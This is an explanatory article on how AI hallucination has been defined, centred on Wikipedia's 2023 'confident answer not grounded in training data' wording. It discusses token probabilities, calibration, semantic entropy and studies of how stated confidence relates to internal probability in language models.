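# Defining AI hallucination as a confident answer not grounded in training data

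## The definition, its source and the first objections

Hallucination is the usual name in artificial intelligence (AI) for output that reads as fact but is false or unsupported. People mostly use the word for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can invent a book title as fluently as they give a correct date. The word became common before people agreed on what it covers. Some researchers count any statement that departs from a document the user supplied, even if it is true, while others count only false statements about the world. In the spring of 2023, Wikipedia's editors offered a different definition, based on the text the system had learned from.

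*Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*, in a copy from May 2023, first defines a hallucination as a "confident" response by an AI system that "does not seem to be justified by its training data". A few lines later, in a comparison with human hallucination, it uses a stronger condition, that the response "cannot be grounded in any of its training data". Whether an answer seems justified depends on who is judging it, but establishing that nothing in the training data could ground it would require a search of all the data.

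The editors illustrated the definition with a chatbot that has no training data about Tesla's revenue. The chatbot internally generates a random number, such as "$13.6 billion", which the algorithm "ranks with high confidence". It then repeatedly gives that figure as Tesla's revenue, without indicating that the number comes from the way it generates text. A footnote cites a December 2022 piece in Fast Company, which the editors describe later in the article. The magazine had asked ChatGPT for a news story on Tesla's last financial quarter and got a coherent story with made-up numbers. ChatGPT's users see only the finished text, so the editors were assuming that the model had learned nothing about Tesla's revenue and that it ranked the figure highly. The example fits the definition only if both assumptions are true.

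### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a token probability for every token in its vocabulary, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely that token is to come next. These probabilities add up to 1. As an illustration, after the words "Tesla's revenue last quarter was $", a model might give 0.20 to "13", 0.15 to "21" and smaller probabilities to hundreds of other tokens. A separate procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text.

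The simplest procedure always picks the most probable token. Chatbots more often sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Top-k sampling, a common variant, limits the draw to the k most probable tokens. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, which Wikipedia's editors cited for their definition, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) report a positive correlation between hallucination and sampling procedures that make output more diverse. They conjecture that the added randomness causes the hallucination.

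Each token also becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. Once the model has written "13", the rest of the figure and any later sentence about growth or profit depend on it. Ji and colleagues describe a related weakness called exposure bias. The model is trained to predict each token from correct preceding text, but in use it predicts from its own output, including any mistakes, so errors can build up, especially in long answers.

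The probabilities come from training, which developers carry out in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token throughout an enormous body of text, and software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually followed more probable. This rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true. In post-training, developers train the model further on material such as sample conversations and people's ratings of answers, which shape how it responds, when it hedges and when it declines. Here, "training corpus" means the text used in both stages.

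A trained model stores what it retains from the training corpus in its parameters and does not look things up in the corpus itself. Researchers call this stored information parametric knowledge. The model can reproduce some passages almost word for word, particularly those that occurred many times. It also uses the prompt, the text it is given to respond to, which may include a document to summarise or web search results. An answer can therefore agree with the prompt but contradict the corpus, or agree with both and still be false.

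### From a source document to a training corpus

Researchers first used the word hallucination in this sense for systems that turn one text into another. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the notion to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original. Ji and colleagues reproduce an example in which the German source says that one can detect something only if inspections are more rigorous, but the system's English version begins "Blood alone moves the wheel of history". A reader can see that this is not a translation by comparing it with the German, without knowing what the system learned in training.

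Research on summarisation kept the same criterion. Ji and colleagues define hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which they call the most inclusive and standard definition in their field. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one says something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Their example is a news text which reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that trials of COVID-19 vaccines had begun. A summary that dates the approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that says China has started trials contains an extrinsic one, since the article does not mention China. That addition may well be true, and Ji and colleagues grant that such additions can make a text more informative.

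This definition contains neither half of Wikipedia's sentence. It does not mention confidence, and the provided source is a text or table that the system receives with its task, not its training data. The survey often discusses training data, but mainly as a cause of hallucination, and in several cases the model hallucinates because it follows its training data well. For example, the WikiBio dataset pairs the infobox of a Wikipedia biography with the article's first sentence, and 62 percent of those sentences contain information that the infobox lacks. A model trained on these pairs learns to add information, so following its training makes it unfaithful to its source. Ji and colleagues also blame parametric knowledge when a model favours what it learned in pretraining over the input.

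The 2023 definition differs in substance from the survey cited in its footnote, most sharply over private data. In the survey, Ji and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others, who prompted language models to reproduce email addresses, telephone numbers and physical addresses from the training corpus. Ji and colleagues count this as a form of hallucination because the details do not occur in the source input. Under the 2023 definition it could hardly be one, because the details are in the training corpus.

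The change from a provided source to training data may have begun with the survey by Ji and colleagues, where the meaning of "source" depends on the task. It is the document in summarisation, the earlier conversation or a set of reference sentences in dialogue, and world knowledge in question answering. Someone who asks a chatbot a bare question supplies no document, so if the answer is still to be unfaithful to something, the text the model learned from is an obvious candidate. The comparison with psychology also helps explain the choice. Ji and colleagues quote a definition of human hallucination as a percept without an appropriate stimulus from the outside world. Wikipedia's editors, drawing the parallel, needed an equivalent of the outside world for a model and chose its training data. This explanation is a reconstruction from the two texts, but it accounts for the phrase "cannot be grounded",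 which comes directly after the sentence about human perception.

Wikipedia's definition departs from its source, but other writers have made similar changes. *Text Generation* (2024), a review of the field, cites Ji and colleagues for the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, but defines intrinsic hallucination as output unfaithful to "the training data or input text". *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) instead broadens extrinsic hallucination, defining it as output that neither the supplied context nor an external knowledge base can verify. Liu and colleagues also describe HalluLens, a set of tests from 2025 that measures extrinsic hallucination against a model's pretraining data.

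### Where "confident" came from

The other half of Wikipedia's sentence, the word "confident", has a different source. The survey mentions confidence in passing when it describes methods. One group trains a "confidence score" to keep a system that describes tables attending to its input, and another reports more confident and correct answers from a model that also learns to extract the reasons for them. The survey comes closest to Wikipedia's "confident" when Ji and colleagues write that hallucinated text gives the impression of being fluent and natural.

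Elsewhere in the article, Wikipedia's editors seem to have added the idea of confidence themselves. Ji and colleagues wrote that large pretrained models "prioritize" parametric knowledge over the input. Wikipedia says instead that hallucinations arise if the system is "overconfident in its hardwired knowledge", which turns a claim about which source the model favors into one about how confident it is. This paraphrase is also hard to reconcile with the article's opening, since hardwired knowledge comes from the training data.

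Companies had been using the word in public for some time. In July 2021 Facebook AI (2021) announced BlenderBot 2.0, a chatbot that could search the internet, and complained that its earlier BlenderBot and OpenAI's GPT-3 "infamously hallucinate knowledge", which it explained as confidently stating incorrect information. The same company, by then renamed Meta, later warned of hallucinations, which it defined more concisely as "confident statements that are not true". Wikipedia's May 2023 version dates this warning to August 2022, at the release of BlenderBot 3, while later versions date it to July 2021, at the release of BlenderBot 2.

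The earlier date does not fit Facebook AI's own announcement, which contains the idea but not the phrase. The later date has better support, since Wikipedia's footnote in the 2023 copy cites a news report of 8 August 2022 about Meta's new chatbot, BlenderBot 3. Two days before that report, a reader commented on a passage from the bot's FAQ under *Eliza reborn?* (2022), a post about the bot on the linguistics blog Language Log. He accepted that "hallucination" was the entrenched term but objected that when humans "confidently say things that aren't true, it's called confabulation". His wording closely follows Meta's. Meta AI (2022) used plainer language in its main announcement, and required users of the demonstration to acknowledge that the bot could make "untrue or offensive statements".

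Under Meta's formula, a confident statement is a hallucination if it is untrue, regardless of what the system learned. Facebook AI's 2021 post includes a case where this matters. GPT-3 and the first BlenderBot still placed the American football player Tom Brady with the New England Patriots, although he had since won a Super Bowl with Tampa Bay. If stated confidently, this is a hallucination in Meta's sense, even though older text in the models' training data supported it. The 2023 definition appears to combine Meta's word "confident" with a modified version of the survey's standard. No footnote credits Meta for the word, but the article quotes the company's formula, so the editors knew it.

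Image recognition may also have influenced the definition, which the article applies to that field too. In image recognition, confidence is a technical term for the score a classifier attaches to a label. The article cites a manipulated picture of two men on skis that Google's image software labelled as 91 percent likely to be a dog. A definition written to cover both classifiers and chatbots could easily have taken the word "confident" from the former without anyone settling what it meant for the latter. The clause about training data also matters for image recognition. Some researchers argued that a classifier that mistakes a doctored image of a dog for a cat may be responding to faint patterns that do accompany cats in real photographs. In that case the training data would justify the label, and the error would only look like a hallucination. Others replied that such models rely on superficial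 statistics.

Wikipedia's definition no longer includes the word "confident", but other definitions have kept the idea. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology included it in its 2024 definition of "confabulation", the name it prefers for the phenomenon. An undated help page from Baylor University Libraries, *What is hallucination (in models like ChatGPT)?*, explains that a model outputs false information as if it were true and "may sound very confident". The word "sound" attributes the confidence to the prose.

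### The objections of April 2023

In April 2023 readers took issue with both parts of the definition on the article's talk page, where contributors discuss changes to the text. One question was whether "confidence" is a statistical term or describes a way of writing. The Tesla example does not settle it, because it contains both. That the algorithm ranks the figure "with high confidence" is a statement about numbers inside the system. That the chatbot gives the figure without any warning about its origin is a statement about the wording that reaches the user. The editors let the two go together, but they can come apart. A sampled figure may have had a low probability and still appear in a flat assertion, and a model may write "probably" in front of a figure to which it gave nearly all of its probability. A user can see the wording and usually nothing else. (The linguist Emily Bender, whom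 the article quotes, had already rejected the adjective altogether, on the ground that confidence requires feeling.)

The other objection was that the training data may itself be corrupted. If a thousand documents in the corpus gave the wrong figure of $13.6 billion for Tesla's revenue, a chatbot that repeated it would be grounding its answer in its training data, so under the definition it would not be hallucinating. A user who relies on the figure could not tell whether the chatbot had made it up or repeated it from the data.

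One can reply that the distinction is useful, and some people were drawing it at the time. Fortune (2023), in a February report on the harm done by chatbot errors, distinguished systems that hallucinate from systems that "merely pick up something that is factually wrong from their training data". The two errors have different causes and remedies. Cleaning the corpus would help with a copied error but might do nothing for an invented one. However, "justified" is an awkward word for this distinction, because in ordinary usage a bad source may explain a false belief without justifying it. The definition also doesn't specify whether a claim only has to appear in the corpus or whether the text must also be reliable. The softer verb "seem" doesn't help much, since most readers have no access to the corpus and will go by whether the answer looks wrong.

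By early 2024 the editors had replaced both parts of the definition. In a copy from February of that year, Wikipedia's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* defines a hallucination as a response that contains "false or misleading information presented as fact". The response now has to be false or misleading rather than unsupported by the training data, and confidence remains only in how the statement is presented. The editors kept the example of a chatbot inventing a figure of $13.6 billion, but the figure is now for an unnamed company's financial report, with no mention of Tesla. They also dropped the high internal ranking and the stipulation that the model had no data on the subject. The comparison with human psychology still partly reflects the old view, since it associates AI hallucinations with "unjustified responses or beliefs". The new opening was still in place in 2026, with only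 small changes of grammar.

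## Confidence as a probability

The 2023 definition can be read statistically, so that a confident answer is one the model gives a high probability. But a language model computes probabilities only for single tokens. Two more steps are needed to get the probability of a claim, such as that Tesla's revenue was $13.6 billion, and these steps can change the number considerably.

### From tokens to sentences to answers

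The probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities, each computed from the question and the tokens already written:

P(sentence | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The earlier Tesla illustration used invented probabilities of 0.20 for "13" and 0.15 for "21". Suppose the model nearly always continues "13" with ".6 billion", but after "21" it spreads its probability evenly over the ten possible decimals. The complete figure $13.6 billion then has a probability of almost 0.20, while each figure from $21.0 billion to $21.9 billion has about 0.015. Dozens of other figures share the remaining 0.65, none with more than 0.02.

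The model also has to choose how to begin its reply. Suppose it opens with "Tesla's revenue last quarter was $" half the time, with "It was $" in 30 percent of cases and with the bare figure in the other 20 percent, and that its probabilities for the figures are the same after each opening. Three sentences then give the figure of $13.6 billion, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. As replies to this question they mean the same thing, so the answer probability is their sum, 0.20. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define it in this way:

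P(answer | question) = Σ P(s | question), summed over all sentences s that express the answer

Sentence probability is a poor guide to what a model would most often assert. It falls as sentences get longer, because each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1, and it also depends on how common the words are. For these reasons, Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, call it only a weak signal of truth. They add that a sentence may have more correct completions than incorrect ones, so a single false completion can outrank every true one. For example, if a false answer has one wording with probability 0.3 and the true answer has seven wordings with probability 0.1 each, the most probable sentence is false although the most probable answer, at 0.7, is true.

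A common correction for length is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. Farquhar and colleagues use it and report that it has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification. Averaging can also give a guess too high a score. If the figure "13.6 billion" consists of four tokens, the first with probability 0.20 and the others with almost 1, the average, converted back from logarithms, is about 0.67 (the fourth root of 0.20). The three predictable tokens raise the score without making the figure any more likely. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found that the tokens after the first often had high probabilities whether or not the answer was correct, so they measured only the answer's first token.

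### Ranking first and being probable

In the Tesla distribution, the model assigns $13.6 billion a probability of about one in five, at least ten times that of any other figure. A chatbot that always picks the most probable token will give this figure every time. One that samples will give it in about one conversation in five and a different figure in the others. Either way, the chatbot states its figure flatly, although the model gave most of its probability to other answers. The chatbot in Wikipedia's example repeats its figure, but this does not show that the figure had a high probability, because the repetition may come from the procedure that picks the tokens.

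Ranking can mislead in another way, because the model commits itself to each token before it has produced the rest of the sentence. Azaria and Mitchell's main example begins "Pluto is the". Since Pluto was long the smallest planet, "smallest" is a plausible next word, but it leaves few true ways to go on. An early version of GPT-4, given "Pluto is the smallest", continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false, as Pluto is one of the two largest. Azaria and Mitchell suggest a true ending, that Pluto is the smallest body ever classified as a planet, but few texts would phrase it like that. (Even this ending is doubtful, because astronomers counted the much smaller Ceres as a planet for some decades after its discovery in 1801.)

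Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives 0.3 to "smallest" and then 0.8 to the false ending. The whole statement has a probability of only 0.24, although its ending makes it look confident. The 0.8 measures how well the ending fits the words before it. Azaria and Mitchell also mention a model that has written that Tiztoutine, a small town in Morocco, "has a population of". The model must now supply a number, even if the training data contains none. The dollar sign in the Tesla sentence has the same effect. Almost all the probability after it goes to tokens that can begin a sum of money, and very little goes to an admission that the model has no figure.

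### Calibration

A probability of 0.20 may be entirely appropriate for a guess. The usual test is calibration, the match between probability and frequency. A model is calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the answers to which it gives probability p are right:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

To measure how far a model departs from this, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers, and then they average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

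ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy(b) − confidence(b) |, summed over the bins b

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions. The upper bin holds 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.9, but only 42 of them, or 70 percent, are right. The lower bin holds 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.5, and 20 of them are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12, all from overconfidence in the upper bin.

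A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.6 and was right 60 percent of the time would have a calibration error of 0, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Researchers who want to detect errors therefore report another measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An uncertainty score that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

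Calibration matters for the 2023 definition because it limits how often a confident answer can be false. If "confident" means a probability of at least 0.9, no more than about one in ten of a calibrated model's confident answers will be wrong. This limit does not hold for a model that has lost its calibration, which can happen during post-training. A theorem also links calibration to a minimum error rate, but it concerns facts that are rare in the training data and so is relevant to grounding.

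### What post-training does to the probabilities

OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training had made GPT-4 less well calibrated, and most later work on other models agrees. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarizes the evidence that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, while instruction tuning (further training on sample requests and responses) and reinforcement learning from human feedback worsen calibration even when they improve accuracy. It attributes this partly to benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model scores better if it guesses.

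*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) compares open models with and without instruction tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Tuning led to visible overconfidence regardless of the instruction dataset, which differed between models. Label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct token slightly below 1 and shares the remainder among the other tokens, reduced the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports the same benefit on a multilingual version of the test.

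Theory gives some reason to expect instruction tuning to do less harm. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a model should be calibrated over the meanings of its answers if it learned by cross-entropy loss, the standard objective for next-token prediction, which instruction tuning on examples also uses. This prediction applies only if the questions resemble the training data and the model can, in effect, predict the spread of its own answers before it writes the first token. An exam such as MMLU may well fall outside an instruction dataset, so the theory and the test results can both be right. In that case, the theory offers little assurance for questions unlike those in the tuning data. It gives no reason to expect calibration in models trained by reinforcement learning, though it does not rule it out.

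Some of the damage may come from the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier work had measured tuned models only in that format, and asks whether they are miscalibrated in general or only when they play the assistant. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a 2026 finding by Sanz-Guerrero and others that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own output than when the user supplies it. The wording of the question also matters. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) finds that the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 2 was well calibrated on single phrasings of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on how the question was worded.

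Post-training need not have this effect. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that uses differences in the model's own token-level confidence as the reward. It improved calibration on tests of arithmetic and multiple-choice reasoning without reducing accuracy. But developers have to aim for this, and in many released models the probabilities have risen. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 open models and found that the instruction-tuned ones often gave their chosen option a probability close to 1, which is separate from the certainty they express in words. A probability of 0.95 therefore means less in a tuned model than in a pretrained one.

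### Semantic entropy and the errors it catches

The probability of one answer does not show how the rest is distributed. An answer with 0.4 might have a single rival with 0.6 or sixty rivals with 0.01 each. Semantic entropy, developed by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar and tested on a larger scale by Farquhar and colleagues, measures the spread over meanings. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten.
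2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" form one group. A second language model judges the entailment.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the sums so that they total 1, and compute the entropy, SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c), where c runs over the groups.

If all ten answers mean the same, the entropy is 0. In the Tesla example, ten samples might give $13.6 billion twice and eight other figures once each. A simpler variant, for models whose probabilities are not accessible, uses each group's share of the sample, which is 0.2 for the repeated figure and 0.1 for each of the others. With natural logarithms the entropy is then 2.16, close to the 2.30 that ten different answers would produce. This example is invented, but Farquhar and colleagues report a similar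 real case. They asked Llama 2 Chat for the function of the protein stard10, which transfers lipids. Different answers said that it regulates a signalling pathway, the cell's internal skeleton, genetic recombination or lipid metabolism, each in a fluent declarative sentence.

Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, reached an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, against 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings. But it also makes mistakes. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, the model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The algorithm put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

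The method works for errors that Farquhar and colleagues call arbitrary, in which the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say it cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data. All the model's samples would fall into one group, so the entropy would be 0.

### False answers with high probability

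Simhi and colleagues set out to show that some high-probability errors are not learned misconceptions. They took questions from two collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and kept those that a model answered correctly in one run with the most probable tokens and in five sampled runs. They then placed a harmless passage before each question. In one version, a childlike speaker asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students prepare for a test, and the text contains a few deliberate mistakes. The added passages made the models get some of these questions wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in these cases by the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the next most probable token's, and semantic entropy.

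The errors were uncommon, but between 10 and 40 percent of them were above the threshold for certainty. In one test, the tuned version of the Mistral model produced about 1,300 errors of this kind and 16,500 correct answers. Tuning again raised the probabilities. About a fifth of the pretrained Mistral model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the tuned version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. When asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, the tuned model correctly answered "Scholastic" without the added passage, but with it answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99.

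Simhi and colleagues compared the high-certainty errors that a model made under the two passages and found far more overlap than in random subsets of its errors, so the high-certainty errors were not random noise. Some of their printed examples are weak, though, because they filtered out synonyms and near matches but counted any other departure from the reference answer as an error. One model said that Molly Parker played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer was June Lockhart, but Parker played the role in the 2018 remake. Another model answered "species richness" to a question about the number of species in an area, which is arguably better than the reference answer, "biodiversity". The true share of high-certainty errors may therefore be somewhat lower than they report.

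*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same group, supports the main finding. It sorts errors by whether the model can produce the correct answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one. The researchers tested the first distinction by steering, which means altering the model's internal activations as it runs. Steering removed up to 22 percent of the errors on questions the model could answer and less than 8 percent of the others, as expected if the correct answer was available only in the former. Errors that models made with certainty even though they could produce the correct answer accounted for 9 to 43 percent of cases. The classification also includes models that lack the correct answer and are certain of a wrong one, either because they memorised a falsehood or because they made up something plausible. Wikipedia's Tesla chatbot, with no data and a high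 internal ranking, would belong here, so the editors' example is at least possible.

### How well uncertainty tracks hallucination

Wrong answers thus occur at both high and low probability, and how useful probability is as a warning depends on the proportion of each. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 ways of computing uncertainty on four tasks. The first used RAGTruth, a collection of summaries and other texts written from supplied documents, in which human annotators marked every passage that the document contradicts or does not support. The other three come from HalluLens, which uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for what a model should have seen in pretraining. They cover short answers, long answers, and questions about things that do not exist, where the right response is to say so. The models were two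 versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral, all small and old by 2026 standards, because RAGTruth has human labels only for a fixed set of responses.

The table gives the average AUROC over the three models for some of the scores. The claim-conditioned score takes the most likely alternatives to each token and compares the total probability of those that keep the meaning with the total probability of those that contradict it.

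| Score | Faithfulness to a document | Short answers | Long answers | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Sentence (or text) probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Number of tokens in the response | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

On short factual questions with single-claim answers, all the probability-based scores in the table carry some information. On faithfulness to a document, semantic entropy did worse than chance, meaning that responses with hallucinations tended to score as more certain than those without. None of the other scores in the table did better there than a simple token count, which is informative because longer texts contain more hallucinations. For the larger Llama model, the rate rose from 27 percent in the shortest fifth of responses to 85 percent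 in the longest. Semantic entropy plausibly failed because it suits sentences with one claim, as Farquhar and colleagues remark. Two texts of 200 tokens rarely entail each other completely, so ten samples may form ten groups whether or not they contain errors.

The best score also changed from task to task. When Agnimo and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the task, the rankings of the 46 scores barely correlated, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.09 to 0.13 (1 is perfect agreement). Rankings for different models on the same task were more similar, at 0.30 to 0.71. The study tested only three models, so its exact values may not hold for current systems. It does show that support and probability under the model are different properties of a text, even when the probability gives some evidence of support. The word "confident" in the 2023 definition is therefore a separate condition,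 which excludes some unsupported answers from the class of hallucinations.

### What the definition covers on this reading

Which answers the word "confident" excludes depends on how probable an answer must be. If ranking first is enough, every answer from a chatbot that always picks the top token comes close to qualifying, and the word excludes almost nothing. If the answer must be more probable than all others together, the threshold is 0.5, and the invented $13.6 billion, with a probability of 0.20, is no longer a hallucination. Neither are the shifting accounts of stard10. People usually have such fabrications in mind when they say "hallucination", but the definition would exclude them because the model spread its probability over many fabrications instead of concentrating it on one.

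The definition would still count errors like the Rowling answer as hallucinations, provided that nothing in the training data supports them. It would exclude learned misconceptions, which also have high probabilities, because the model took them from its data. This leaves a fairly narrow class of unsupported answers to which the model gives high probabilities. These answers matter in practice because a system that withholds only improbable answers will let them through. As a general definition of hallucination, however, it leaves out much of what semantic entropy was designed to find.

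Researchers have to choose the cut-off, because no fact about the model determines it. Simhi and colleagues chose the value that minimised the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it. This rule is reasonable, but its result depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. When they kept the natural proportions, the cut-off was lower and more errors counted as certain, so they used equal numbers to make the test stricter. Even then, one of the examples they print as highly certain has a probability of 0.31. Someone building a medical tool who worries more about missed errors than false alarms could defend a different cut-off. Any fixed cut-off also has the problem that instruction tuning can raise an answer's probability above it without changing what the training data supports.

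One must also decide which probability to compare with the cut-off. Agnimo and colleagues note that uncertainty for generated text has no generally accepted definition. The Tesla answer has a probability of 0.10 as the sentence the user reads and 0.20 as a claim, while its figure scores 0.67 when averaged over tokens. With a cut-off of 0.5, the answer counts as confident only on the last measure.

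## Confidence as tone, and how far it matches probability

"Confident" can also describe how an answer sounds. This reading fits what users see of a chatbot. An answer can sound confident by containing no hedges, by explicitly claiming certainty, or by leaving the reader sure that it is right. Researchers measure these separately because any one can occur without the others.

### Hedges, stated certainty and readers' impressions

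An answer has an assertive tone if it states its claim without a hedge such as "probably", "I think" or "as far as I know". Researchers call these phrases epistemic markers and often use a language model to find them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, did this for the answers of 13 models. They checked 300 samples by hand and found that the extraction had missed no markers and that 97 percent of those it reported were genuine. What counts as a marker is still debatable. In one of their examples, GPT-5 wrote that colder oceans are "often more hostile" to algae. The procedure recorded "often" as a marker, although the word describes frequency and expresses no doubt about the claim.

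Hedges also differ in strength, so Liu and Cohan had a model rate the decisiveness of each sentence from 0 to 1. The rating is meant to estimate how decisive a person would find the sentence. On 800 texts that people had already rated, the model's scores correlated with the average human scores at 0.68.

Verbalised confidence is a degree of certainty that a model writes out, usually because it was prompted to. It may be a number, such as a score from 0 to 10, or a phrase, such as "very confident". It need not match the model's tone, because a model can state a claim flatly and still give it a low score.

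To find out how certain an answer makes its readers, researchers have to ask them, most directly by showing them the text and asking how likely the answer is to be right. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, instead developed a questionnaire about how reliable an answer seems. They tried it on 193 people with no professional experience of AI, who put their own questions to chatbots in sessions designed to provoke hallucinations. On a scale from −1 to 1, the participants gave the answers 0.34 for factual accuracy but only 0.09 for being presented without deception. Nobody checked the answers, so the study doesn't show how often confidently worded answers were wrong, but it does suggest that people judge an answer's presentation separately from its accuracy.

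### Tone as a condition for hallucination

Tone is an awkward condition in a definition because chatbots make flat assertions by default. Liu and Cohan note that models habitually express even false claims in decisive language. If "confident" means only "unhedged", nearly every answer meets the condition, and the 2023 definition depends almost entirely on its other part, about training data. The word matters only when the model hedges. Suppose a chatbot invents a scientific paper, complete with authors, a journal and page numbers. Under this reading, the citation is a hallucination if the chatbot states it flatly, but not if it arrives at the same citation in the same way and adds "I think", even though the paper does not exist in either case.

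One can reply that the hedge matters because "I think" gives the reader a cue to check the citation, which a flat citation does not. Müller and colleagues similarly object that the usual taxonomies of hallucination compare the text with a reference and ignore the reader. These taxonomies give the same label to a hedged error that the user notices and discounts as to a confident error that the user acts on. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, regard an appropriately hedged error as a hypothesis for the user to consider.

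This reply works only if hedges are informative, and Yona and colleagues themselves point out that a model that hedges everything equally gives no signal. If a chatbot began every sentence with "I think", readers could not tell which citations to check, yet on the tone reading the chatbot would never hallucinate. A developer might achieve this with a single line of instructions. Hedges may also lower readers' confidence less than expected. Liu and Cohan reprint a survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider in which the median reader took "we believe" to mean a probability of 0.75, slightly above the 0.70 for "probably". A reader who thinks an invented paper has a 75% chance of existing may well cite it.

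The case for including tone in the definition therefore depends partly on how closely a model's wording follows its probabilities.

### Stated confidence against internal probability

Zhang and colleagues tested this for verbalised confidence in 30 models, 16 pretrained and 14 instruction-tuned, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They prompted each model for an answer and a confidence score from 0 (no belief) to 10 (full confidence). In eight classification tasks, the model chose from a few options, such as when deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers measured its internal confidence as the probability of the chosen option, after rescaling the options' probabilities to add up to 1. In two generation tasks, the model wrote its own answer, and they measured internal confidence using semantic entropy over five sampled answers.

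They compared the scores on the classification tasks in three ways. Association is the correlation between stated and internal confidence across questions. Magnitude agreement is how close the two are after the stated score is divided by ten. Only the third measure, calibration, depends on whether the answers are right. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to its answers to three questions and states scores of 8, 9 and 10. The association is perfect, but each score, divided by ten, is 0.3 higher than the probability. If the model states a 6 each time, the scores are close to the probabilities but do not distinguish between the questions.

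For individual questions, the correlation between stated and internal confidence averaged only 0.135, so one score accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in the other. When Zhang and colleagues took the mean of each score for every combination of model, task and prompt, the means correlated at 0.48, but much of this is probably because the tuned models had higher means on both. The correlation between the means was 0.26 among pretrained models alone and practically zero among tuned models.

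The next table compares the two kinds of model question by question.

| Measure | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated with internal confidence | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between stated and internal confidence | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The difference in correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.054), and the difference in distance is small. The difference in calibration is large and statistically very clear, so the tuned models' scores were worse as probabilities even though they may have ranked the answers slightly better.

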